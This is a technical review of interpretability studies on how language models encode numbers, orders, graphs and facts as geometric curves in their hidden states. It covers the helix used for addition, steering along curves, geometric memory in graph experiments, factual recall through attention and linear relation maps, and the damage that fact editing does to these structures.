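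The researchers then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Moving in a straight line towards 700 brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions far too spread out. Moving along the curve changed the mean while the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

However, the model also makes widely spread predictions without intervention. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Moving the hidden state along the straight line is a poor way to change only the mean, but it may still lead to outputs that the model could produce on its own.

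The same study shows why a good probe may not provide a good direction for steering. Linear probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 worked less and less well further along the curve, because the useful direction keeps changing even though the mean is linearly decodable everywhere.

An independent researcher who repeated the experiments got the same curves and steering results, but could not reproduce some of the published probe numbers, even with the original code. An apparent drop in dimension at the last layer disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different algorithm. These discrepancies don't affect the comparison between steering along the curve and steering along a straight line.

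### Adding numbers with a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine coordinates describe much of how the models represent a number a. One is a itself, and the others are:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T gives a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one position, so the circle encodes the last digit. A circle combined with a straight axis makes a helix, and the researchers also use "helix" for all four circles combined with one axis.

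We add numbers on a circle by adding their angles, as on a clock. On the circle for 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

GPT-J seems to add two numbers in stages. At each number's token, it represents the number as a point on the helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy this information to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 produce the helix point for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 convert it into an answer.

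To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's hidden state with the point on the helix for the right number. The right answer's score rose by 7.21. Inserting the right number's actual hidden state raised it by 8.34, and inserting only its first nine principal components raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore keeps most of what the model needs for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order didn't work.

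The helix captures only part of the representation. Principal components did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The researchers also couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine two helix points into a third. Llama was the most accurate of the three models, with 98% of its answers correct, but the helix of the sum explained its answers less well than it explained the other two models' answers. Llama may use several methods at once.

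Llama also appears to use its addition mechanism for the calendar questions described earlier. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers.

### What comes from the prompt and what from training

These curves depend to different degrees on what the model learned in training. Wurgaft and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the prompt supplies the whole arrangement. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, so the model could not have learned in training which words were neighbours. They then gave the model a long list of the words, ordered by a random walk between neighbouring squares. With enough context, the model's hidden states formed a curved version of the grid, and moving a hidden state along one axis changed the predicted row with little effect on the column.

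| Case | Worked out from the prompt | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Word grid | Which words are neighbours | How to track neighbours |
| Line length | Current count and line width | Length of each token, how to count and compare |
| Lists of numbers | Mean and standard deviation | Order of the numbers |
| Addition | The particular sum | Helix of numbers, how to add |
| Weekdays | Which day is the answer | Order of the days |

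The order of the days is a fact about the world that isn't given in the questions, so it must be stored in the weights. In the first three cases, the model mainly applies a learned procedure to new information. None of these experiments tests whether a model stores separate facts, such as the capital of France, along a curve.

### Building the helix in during training

The helix develops by itself in ordinary training. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, asked whether a model would learn addition faster if they imposed the helix from outside. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

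L = L_text + λ [1 − CKA(H, F)]

L_text is the usual prediction error, H contains the model's hidden states for the numbers 0–999, and F contains their ideal positions on the helix. To calculate CKA, one subtracts the mean from each set and then, within each set, takes the dot product of the vectors for every pair of numbers. CKA is 1 if the two tables of dot products are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The helix can therefore have any size and lie anywhere in latent space, as long as the numbers are arranged correctly relative to each other.

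Hong and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 300 million tokens of web text, with addition problems making up 2% of the tokens. They applied the extra term only between 5% and 40% of the way through training, because it worked less well from the first step. The accuracy on new problems, averaged over the whole of training, was:

| Parameters | Without the helix | With the helix |
|---|---|---|
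| 53 million | 18% | 70% |
| 190 million | 29% | 79% |
| 505 million | 24% | 77% |

Because these are averages and not final scores, they partly measure how early a model learns. When the 53-million-parameter models trained on four times as much text, those without the helix also reached 90%, and the gap between the averages shrank to 16.5 points.

With more arithmetic in the training text, the helix raised the average by 23 to 36 points at nine model sizes up to 1.07 billion parameters. When the amount of text stayed the same, the gain tended to grow with size, mainly because larger models without the helix did slightly worse than smaller ones. The method also worked on an early checkpoint of a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. With further training on addition, the model reached 90% about five times sooner with the helix and ended at 100%, compared with about 95% without it.

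The researchers also imposed six shapes at once, including a sphere for cities and a lattice for physical dimensions. At 1.07 billion parameters, average accuracy rose on all six concepts, by 49.9 points for numbers and 45.0 for dimensions. But for every concept except numbers, the imposed shape encodes the answers to the test questions. Those gains show that a model can learn to use a structure it is given, but not that it would discover the structure itself.

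Several controls link the gain for numbers to the arrangement itself. A helix with its numbers shuffled gave no gain. The correct helix helped OLMo-2 with addition and subtraction but lowered its accuracy on multiplication by 11–12 points. Moving a trained model's hidden states onto a perfect helix never helped, but giving a number another number's coordinates ruined the answers wherever the model could add.

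But using one circle per digit worked almost as well as the helix. The helix mostly supplies place value. The tokenizer in these experiments turns every number up to 999 into a single token, so the model otherwise has to learn that 47 means four tens and seven units. In a test with two-digit numbers, splitting the numbers into digits made the model learn 6.6 times faster without any helix, and adding a helix then helped little.

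### Directions or curves?

The view that hidden states represent concepts along curves overlaps with the linear representation hypothesis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe a hidden state as a sum of points from several manifolds. If each manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual sum of directions. They also caution that "manifold" is partly a convention, and that nobody has established whether real hidden states meet the strict mathematical definition.

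The choice affects what researchers see when they use sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder can rebuild the circle of months with four directions (up, down, left and right), using at most two at a time. It can also use twelve directions, each active only near one month. Both versions preserve the circle, but someone who inspects the twelve directions one by one will find twelve separate features and may never notice the circle. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders often mix the two solutions, using many overlapping directions for a single curve.

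In one example from a language model, Goodfire's researchers found a curve of words that runs from perfect rhymes for "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes like "car" to poor ones like "wire". They published a list of 23 autoencoder features that together rebuild the curve. The features' automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, names of parties in legal opinions, and descriptions of triangles, but none is about rhyme. The labelling may be partly at fault. Goodfire also does not report an intervention on this curve, so the model may not use it to choose rhymes.

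The line-length study gives more favorable evidence for autoencoders. Ten features were enough to rebuild the curve of 150 character counts with only mild kinks, and autoencoders of different sizes found similar features. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They found the curve through the features, and it gave them a simpler explanation of the mechanism. They call the extra work of understanding many separate features a "complexity tax".

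Straight directions also remain useful for steering. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* says that they work when the concept lies on a straight line. They can also work on a curve if the move is short. On a circle of twelve months, the midpoint between two neighbours is 97% as far from the centre as the months are, while the midpoint between opposite months is the centre. Long jumps can also succeed if only the endpoint matters. The line-length intervention replaced one average with another by adding a single difference vector, although the right vector depended on both counts. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the Jacobian lens experiments needed no path between the two.

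Fitting a curve also takes more preparation than building a direction. Researchers can build a direction from just two groups of examples, such as formal and informal sentences, but to fit the curves described here they needed examples for many values of a concept and had to know the order of those values. Weekdays and character counts meet these conditions, but it is less clear what the intermediate values of honesty would be, or how to collect examples of them.

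## When memorised facts form a map: the graph experiments

The days of the week have an order that a model can use to arrange them. Many other facts, such as which city is the capital of which country, follow no pattern, and researchers have often assumed that a model stores them one by one, as in a lookup table. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* by training models on links between made-up items. The models usually arranged the items into a kind of map, on which even items that never appeared together in training had meaningful positions relative to each other.

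The items are the nodes of a graph, connected by the links. Each node is a token with no meaning of its own, and each link is a separate fact to memorise, such as that node 52 can follow node 17. The researchers found the maps mainly in the embedding table, which is part of the weights, so the maps are evidence about how a model stores facts and not only about what it computes while reading a text.

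### Two ways to store a link

In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary, for example random vectors that are nearly perpendicular, and a separate matrix W holds the links. With Φ(u) for the embedding of node u, the score for node v after node u is:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all linked pairs

This score is high only if u and v are linked. In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves carry the links:

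score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Suppose three nodes, a, b and c, have links from a to b and from b to c, and their embeddings start out perpendicular, as (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). In associative memory, training changes only W, so the embeddings of a and c stay perpendicular.

In geometric memory, training has to raise the dot products a·b and b·c, so it moves linked nodes towards each other. Suppose one step adds half of b's vector to a and to c, and half of a's and c's vectors to b. The result is:

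- a = (1, 0.5, 0)
- b = (0.5, 1, 0.5)
- c = (0, 0.5, 1)

Both links now have a score of 1, and a·c has risen from 0 to 0.25, although a and c never appeared together. They became more alike because both moved towards b.

The 0.25 comes from the two-step route between a and c. Let A be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The training step changed the table of dot products from the identity matrix I to:

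(I + A/2)² = I + A + A²/4

Each entry of A² counts the two-step routes between two nodes, and there is one such route from a to c. Further steps bring in higher powers of A, and so longer routes. (The example leaves out the part of training that lowers the scores of wrong answers. It also gives a a score of 1.25 with itself, which a real model has to suppress.)

### A task that should be hard

A path-star graph has a root in the centre and many separate arms of equal length. The model receives the leaf at the end of one arm and has to write the path from the root to that leaf. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed this task in 2024 to make models trained on next-token prediction fail.

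The first node after the root is hard to predict. During training, the model is given the correct path so far, so it can find each later node by looking up what follows the previous one. But the first node depends on which arm the leaf is on, so a model with a lookup table would have to trace the links back from the leaf without writing out the steps. Training does little to teach this, because getting most of the lookups right still leads to a wrong node and scores no better than getting none right. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore expect the difficulty to grow exponentially with the length of the path, though nobody has proved this for the task.

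Transformers fail when the prompt lists the links of a new graph each time. They choose the first node of the path at random, even if there are only two arms. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had models memorise one fixed graph. The training data mixed single links, in both directions, with complete paths to 75% of the leaves. The models were then tested on the remaining leaves. They had seen every link on the paths to these leaves, but never the complete paths.

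A 12-layer transformer and Mamba, which has no attention, predicted the unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes and path lengths of 6 to 10, though the largest listed setting, 10,000 arms with a path length of 10, would have about 90,000 nodes. With 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first node is right 0.01% of the time. Accuracy on unseen leaves still reached 100% in some settings when the researchers trained the models only on links and first nodes, so the models can't have learned to choose the first node from the later nodes of a path.

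A map makes the choice much easier. If all the nodes on an arm have similar embeddings, the model only has to find the node next to the root whose embedding best matches the leaf's. To check whether nodes on the same arm had similar embeddings, the researchers drew a heatmap comparing the leaf of each arm with the first node of every arm. The heatmap had a clear diagonal line, showing that leaves best matched the first nodes of their own arms.

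They also froze a transformer's embeddings at random values, and the model failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data. This suggests that the model needs the map, but freezing the embeddings could also hinder training in other ways. A more direct test would be to move a leaf's embedding towards another arm and see whether the predicted first node changes.

On the large graphs, models that had memorised the links in only one direction failed to find paths from the root. On a harder graph, whose arms branched at every node, the transformer still did better than chance, but the task was much more difficult when the training and test paths lay on different arms.

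### Why not a lookup table?

Memorising the links can produce a map even without the path-finding task, which rewards having one. When the researchers trained the models on single links alone, the diagonal still appeared, and it was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. After further training on first nodes, a transformer that had learned only the links also reached high accuracy on unseen leaves, but only briefly. There is therefore less evidence that such a map is reliably useful.

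Limited capacity doesn't explain the maps either. According to an earlier theoretical result, a layer of width 400 can hold about 160,000 (400²) separate links, enough for a graph of 50,000 nodes. Small models with frozen embeddings also learned every link in small graphs, so they had room for a lookup table. With trainable embeddings, the same models built a map, even without weight decay or dropout, two common training methods that limit memorisation.

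Training does not always reach a map faster than a lookup table. In wide, small networks with frozen embeddings, a lookup table stored all the links after two training steps, while a map took about 100 steps in one experiment and about 200 in others. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two-step result used a learning rate that was too high for a map to form. Lookup tables also took 500 to 1,000 steps in some narrower networks.

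A map is also not necessarily more compact than a lookup table. A lookup table's size grows with the number of links and a map's with the number of nodes, and a path-star graph has almost the same number of each. For 10,000 arms and a path length of 6, the researchers' rough formulas give about 34 bits per node for a map and about 16 for a lookup table, or 32 if the table stores each link in both directions.

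These experiments rule out only the simplest version of each explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a subtler measure of simplicity might favour maps. Whether a map forms also depends on the training settings. When a small network started with larger random embeddings and a low learning rate, it stored a ring of nodes as a pure lookup table. A higher learning rate, more weight decay or dropout restored the map.

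### Coarse patterns outlast fine ones

Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied the map without competition from a lookup table by training a model that consists of a single embedding table, used for both input and output. The score for two nodes is the dot product of their embeddings, as in Node2Vec, an older method for placing the nodes of a graph in a space. This model produced tidier maps than the transformers did.

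Its maps follow the eigenmodes of the matrix A − D, where D contains each node's number of links. These are patterns over the nodes, like the eigenmodes of word co-occurrence that place the months on a circle. For example, a root with two arms of three nodes each forms a row of seven. After the constant pattern, the coarsest gives these values, from one leaf to the other:

0.97, 0.78, 0.43, 0, −0.43, −0.78, −0.97

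Multiplying the first leaf's value by that of the first node on its own arm gives 0.97 × 0.43, or 0.42. With the first node on the other arm, the product is −0.42. This coordinate alone is enough to identify the correct arm, although the leaf and the first node never appear together in the training links. Finer patterns change sign more often along the row, so they are less useful for telling which arm a node is on.

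Training favours the coarse patterns, a tendency called spectral bias. Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave their model 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, and used no penalties on large weights. The model still laid out a ring in just two dimensions, although earlier theories of such models had attributed spectral bias to a lack of dimensions, early stopping or such penalties.

They explain this with the formula for how each training step changes the embeddings:

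ΔV = η C V

V is the table of embeddings and η is the learning rate. C measures the gap between how often each node follows another and how often the model predicts that it will. If the starting embeddings are nearly perpendicular and long enough, the model at first predicts that each node follows itself, so C is roughly A − D, apart from an adjustment for the number of links.

All the patterns that distinguish nodes have negative eigenvalues in this matrix, so they shrink, but at different speeds. In the row of seven, the coarsest has an eigenvalue of −0.20 and the finest −3.80. If C stayed the same, ten steps with an η of 0.1 would leave 82% of the coarsest pattern and less than 1% of the finest. In practice, C's eigenvalues for the coarse patterns rise to about zero, so these patterns stop shrinking. By then, the fine ones have almost disappeared.

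The evidence for this account is limited to experiments on small graphs and a partial proof that relies on approximations. The main puzzle, why a transformer builds a map when it has room for a lookup table, can't be resolved by studying a model that has no room for one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers' maps are less tidy because they are mixed with lookup storage, but they don't yet know how to measure the mixture.

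Deeper models sometimes arrange the nodes in a zigzag, with linked nodes far apart and nodes two links apart close together. This helps stop the model from predicting a node as its own neighbour. The zigzag mostly disappeared when the researchers added a link from each node to itself. Embeddings can therefore encode a graph even if the distances between them look disorderly.

### When memorising leaves no map

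Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found no sign of a map for some of the simplest graphs. They trained eight-layer transformers to name a node that follows a given node in graphs of 60 nodes. All the models were at least 99.9% accurate. The researchers then compared the distance between two nodes' final hidden states with the number of links separating the nodes:

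| Graph | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.04 |
| One-way ring | 0.04 |
| Random graph with three links per node | 0.33 |
| Small-world graph | 0.63 |

(The small-world graph is a ring in which each node is linked to its four nearest neighbours, with some links then redirected at random.)

The result for the ring is hard to interpret because the measure penalises even a perfect circle. Along one-way links, the node just behind is 59 steps away, although on a circle it would be a close neighbour. But the chain doesn't have this problem, and the ring and the chain both still did much worse than the other two graphs when the links ran both ways. The test could also miss a zigzag, since it uses only distances.

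A likely reason for the difference is that nearby nodes in a small-world graph share neighbours, which draw them together as b drew a and c together. In a one-way chain, no two nodes have the same successor. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues found maps of small graphs even with one-way links, so whether memorising links produces a map, as it often does, probably depends on training settings too.

### Facts with several relations

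The graphs described so far have only one kind of link, but a person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. Because the facts were random, there was no overall map to discover. Instead, the models stored the answers for each subject in its embedding, roughly as a sum:

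Φ(subject) ≈ M₁a₁ + M₂a₂ + … + M_R a_R

Here a₁ is the vector for the answer under the first relation, and the matrix M₁ moves it into a part of the space reserved for that relation. The MLP then selects the part that matches the question. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of relations, the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects. In their experiments, 128 dimensions were enough for 16 relations, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512.

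They also tested whether the MLP itself stores the facts. They froze a trained model, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated new subject embeddings to encode them. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so its MLP had learned how to select an answer rather than which answer belongs to which subject.

When the embeddings were too small to hold all the facts, 78–84% of the errors were answers that fit the same subject but a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. This resembles a model giving a person's birthplace when asked for their home town, but the researchers did not test whether errors in large language models arise in the same way.

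### Changing one fact on a map

In a lookup table with perpendicular embeddings, subtracting a link's term from W deletes that link and leaves the others unchanged. On a map, deleting a link means moving a node. In the example with a, b and c, the smallest change to a that brings a·b down to 0 also lowers a·c from 0.25 to −0.42.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens to a map when researchers edit a fact. The team arranged the same 2,048 made-up entities in three rings, each in its own random order, and trained a two-layer transformer on facts such as which entity comes two places clockwise in the second ring. The model recalled 94–99% of the facts, and its hidden states formed rings. It was also right on 79–94% of combinations of two relations that it had not seen in training.

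The researchers then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of an MLP layer to replace a single fact. They measured the distortion of the hidden states as:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is the table of distances between all pairs of entities. The edits replaced a correct answer with an entity one to four places away in the same ring. The table below gives the average effects on facts about another ring, which the editing method was supposed to protect:

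| Distance between old and new answer | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 places | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 places | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 places | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Nishi and colleagues call this damage representation shattering. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across edited models, the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much accuracy they lost.

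A high R alone doesn't show that a ring has broken, because doubling every distance gives an R of 1 and leaves the shape intact. The plots do show rings breaking, but the distortion may not cause the drop in accuracy. A distant edit might require a larger change to the weights, which could both distort the hidden states and damage recall. That would also help explain why the other rings were damaged about as much as the edited one.

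Nishi and colleagues made 36 edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example making August, not September, the month eight months after January. The further the new answers were from the right ones, the more the edits distorted the circle of months and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. These edits contradicted the calendar for every month, so they are weak evidence about the effect of changing one isolated fact.

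A geometric memory doesn't have to be this fragile. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models in which they could edit a hidden state to change the answer for one relation while leaving the answers for the others mostly the same. How far an edit spreads may depend on whether facts share a map or occupy separate parts of the space.

Removing a fact raises the opposite problem, because the model may still be able to infer it from the rest of the map. In static word embeddings, for example, the months still formed a circle after researchers erased all the information about pairs of months. Someone who deletes a link from a model should check that the model can't recover it from the positions of other nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect geometric memory to complicate both editing and removal, but they didn't test either.

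### From symbols to real facts

The path-star models were small and trained from scratch, and their accuracy improved only after a couple of thousand passes through the data. A language model's training data may contain a fact only a few times, in varied wording and with names that span several tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues studied real facts in five pretrained models and found that linear probes could often read the answers from the hidden states at a name, but they did not test whether the models use this information.

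Models have been less successful at combining memorised facts in natural language than in the path-star experiments. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested the open-weight models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on chains of facts from the database Wikidata, without letting them write out their reasoning. The models could recall every individual fact, but combined two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models combined up to three facts with at least 94% accuracy. In the path-star experiments, by contrast, models succeeded when they had memorised the facts and failed when the facts were in the prompt.

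*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also describes models as struggling to combine facts they can recall individually. It points out that many earlier tests didn't control for whether the facts had appeared together in training, so a correct answer might reflect a memorised connection rather than a new combination.

Ravfogel and colleagues' theory suggests one reason for the difficulty. To answer a four-step question in a single pass, a model could store every possible answer in the subject's embedding, but with 16 relations there are 16⁴, or 65,536, possible chains. Otherwise it needs an MLP large enough to look up each fact in turn. If the model can write down each intermediate answer, it only has to solve one step at a time.

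Closeness on a map is also less useful for most real questions. In a path-star graph, a model only needs to identify which arm a leaf belongs to. To name the mother of a book's author, it has to follow two specific relations in the right order, and closeness might not distinguish the author's mother from the author's spouse or editor.

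## How a model gets from a name to a fact

A prompt that needs only one fact is easier to trace. In "The capital of France is", the model has to predict "Paris" at the word "is", but "France" is an earlier token. The model could look up the capital at "France" and move the result to "is", or it could move information about the country to "is" and look up the capital there.

### Facts collect at the name

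Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, argued that a model mostly looks up a subject's attributes before selecting the one needed to answer the question. In their account, the early layers add many of these attributes to the hidden state at the subject's name. For France, the attributes might include Paris, Europe and the euro. In later layers, attention at the last token extracts the relevant one.

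The researchers counted an attribute as extracted when it was the top token in what attention added at the last position of the prompt. They then made attention read the subject's hidden states from earlier layers, before enrichment was complete. This cut the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other tokens had a weaker effect, so their representations seem to be ready very early. Enrichment therefore matters for recall, although attention could still extract some attributes before it was complete.

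Results from Ravfogel and colleagues fit this account. They used linear probes to pick the answer from the model's whole vocabulary, given only the hidden state at a name. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank. If the right answers to three questions rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Probes on the embeddings did much worse, and accuracy rose through the middle layers before levelling off.

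The best layer for decoding a fact at the name was roughly 50–80% of the way through the model, later than one might expect if attention extracts facts from the name. By the last third of the layers, changing the input token in Haim and McNamee's calendar questions had less effect than changing the answer. A fact may therefore stay decodable at the name after the model has stopped using it there.

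### Attention heads that add up to an answer

Several attention heads often extract a fact together. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied prompts such as a name followed by "plays the sport of". Subject heads attend to the name and mostly add the right attribute. Relation heads attend to words like "sport" and raise the scores of many sports, without raising the right one more than the others. Mixed heads attend to both the name and the relation words, and have both effects.

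Suppose the name is Serena Williams. A subject head might add 2 each to the scores of "tennis" and "American", while a relation head adds 2 each to "tennis", "football" and "golf". "Tennis" ends up with 4 and the others with 2. Neither head alone singles out "tennis", so the complete answer doesn't have to exist anywhere before the last token.

Subject heads also respond when the question is about a different attribute. A head that retrieves sports can add "tennis" to the hidden state even if the question is where Williams was born. A probe could then find this irrelevant fact.

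### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated the step from a subject to its attribute is. For some relations, they could approximate it with one matrix and one vector:

o ≈ W_r s + b_r

Here s is the hidden state at a subject such as "Miles Davis", and o is the hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The same W_r and b_r should also map the hidden state at "Carol Jantsch" to one from which the model predicts "tuba".

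They calculated W_r and b_r from the model's Jacobian, J, which describes how o responds to tiny changes in s. If F is the model's own computation and s₀ is an example subject, then:

W_r = J and b_r = F(s₀) − J s₀

The calculation is easier to follow with single numbers instead of vectors. If F turns 2 into 5 and rises by 3 per unit near 2, then W_r is 3 and b_r is 5 − 3 × 2 = −1. For an input of 3, the map predicts 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. This prediction is accurate only if F is nearly straight between 2 and 3, which is why the method can fail for some relations.

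Hernandez and colleagues' maps are less specific than they first appeared. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the maps from capital cities to countries and from foods to countries both extract the country associated with the subject. A map fitted to pairs like Tokyo and Japan might therefore also take "sushi" to Japan, without representing what a capital is.

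This overlap also let Christ and colleagues compress a collection of maps with little loss of accuracy. The maps worked on new relations only when those relations were close in meaning to the old ones. A successful map is therefore good evidence that a property can be decoded linearly, but weak evidence that the model stores a separate rule for each relation.

Other studies have extended the original result. Hernandez and colleagues found no linear map from a subject to the answer's vector in the unembedding table, but Ravfogel and colleagues found one using more examples per relation and a different training objective. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier tests used small datasets. Using a new probe, it found that models encode relational properties largely linearly, especially tense, which is a grammatical property rather than a fact about the world.

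Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, argue that models can get from a country to its capital by simple vector arithmetic in a few principal components. Disturbing these components changed 72–100% of the models' answers, compared with 0–25% for other components. This suggests that the answers depend on these components, but the test counted any change in an answer, so it doesn't show that the components contain the capital.

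### Fifty elements on a spiral

Most of these studies look at one attribute at a time. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, chose the periodic table because each element has several related attributes. An element's atomic number is its place in the sequence, its group is its column, and its period is its row. They tested several Llama models on the first 50 elements. For each attribute, they wrote 11 prompts for the model to continue, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", and 11 questions, such as "What is the atomic number of Mg?" They recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer.

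When the prompt named the attribute, linear probes could read its value well in the middle layers and again in the last ones. The answer appeared later among the model's likely next tokens. In a logit lens test of Llama 3 8B with the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is", the answer, 12, entered the top 50 tokens only in much later layers.

They also tested whether they could read an attribute that the prompt didn't mention. Up to the middle layers, they could read an element's group about as accurately from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about its group. In later layers, the prompts about atomic number gave clearly lower accuracy. We would expect this if some attention heads retrieve facts about a subject regardless of the question, and later layers favour the fact needed for the answer.

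In the middle layers, the probe may have learned each element's group from the labels it was trained on, the problem described earlier for capitals. The later drop is more informative because the element is the same in both sets of prompts. The group also became harder to read in the late layers after a question, where the next word is often "The", than after a prompt that led straight to the answer.

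To find the shape in which the model arranges the elements, Lei and Cooper compared several candidates. One was a spiral with these coordinates, where r is the atomic number and g the group:

(cos θ, sin θ, r), with θ = 2πg/18

The periodic table has 18 groups, spaced 20 degrees apart around the spiral. Magnesium, in group 2 with atomic number 12, is at (0.77, 0.64, 12). Calcium is in the same group and has atomic number 20, so it is directly above magnesium at (0.77, 0.64, 20).

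For each shape, the researchers fitted a linear map from the hidden states in Llama 3.1 70B to positions on the shape. They then ran the map backwards to construct a hidden state for an element from its position, without using that element's real hidden state. They inserted this constructed state in layer 20 of 80, at the last word of the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", and recorded which number the model predicted.

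| Shape | Predictions within 2 of the right number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line by atomic number | 38% | 0.89 |
| Grid of number, group and period | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral | 70% | 0.76 |
| Spiral that widens with atomic number | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line with shuffled numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| Widening spiral, prompts about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

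Random guesses would land within 2 of the right number about 10% of the time. The spirals did much better than chance, and better than a grid with the same number of coordinates. Shuffling the angles lowered the score from 70% to 20%, so the groups matter as well as the atomic numbers.

However, the straight line has the highest R², which penalises large errors heavily, so the spirals must have been close more often but further off when they missed. Lei and Cooper prefer to count near misses because the model's own vectors for numbers don't reflect large differences consistently. Part of the spiral's success might also come from how the model represents numbers in general, since prompts that had nothing to do with elements still reached 48%. With only 50 elements, the gap between 70% and the 62% for another shape they tried is just four elements.

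The intervention worked from about layer 20 to layer 30. At later layers, the model increasingly produced words instead of numbers. As with the calendar questions, a change made too late can't undo what other tokens have already contributed.

Lei and Cooper also compared the directions their probes used for different attributes and found them more alike in the middle layers than in the layers just before or after. But atomic number and period rise together through the periodic table, so the probes for them should point in similar directions even if the model treats the two attributes separately. Lei and Cooper call this overlap "superposition", a word that most other researchers use for a different idea.

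### What a single neuron adds

The facts in a hidden state have to come from the weights, and researchers have looked for many of them in the MLP layers. The units inside an MLP are called neurons. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

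The activations a₁, a₂, … depend on the text, but the vectors w₁, w₂, … are the same for every text, so each neuron can only move the hidden state forwards or backwards along a single line.

Researchers have usually labelled neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output. They read each neuron's vector with the Jacobian lens, which shows which tokens a vector generally makes more likely.

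One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about John as the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems confusing if we look only at when it fires, and an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't include the name.

In this model, each activation is the product of a gate and a second number, which can be negative. If the gate is nearly closed, the neuron adds almost nothing. The gate of the "John" neuron opens only when the second number is negative, so the neuron adds a vector in the direction of −w, not w.

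A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

### Why one fact takes many neurons

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They found that models recall facts through several paths. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and that score is 5 higher than the next-best answer's. Switching off any one neuron reduces the lead to 4, so the model still gives the right answer. At least six must be switched off before the other answer scores higher.

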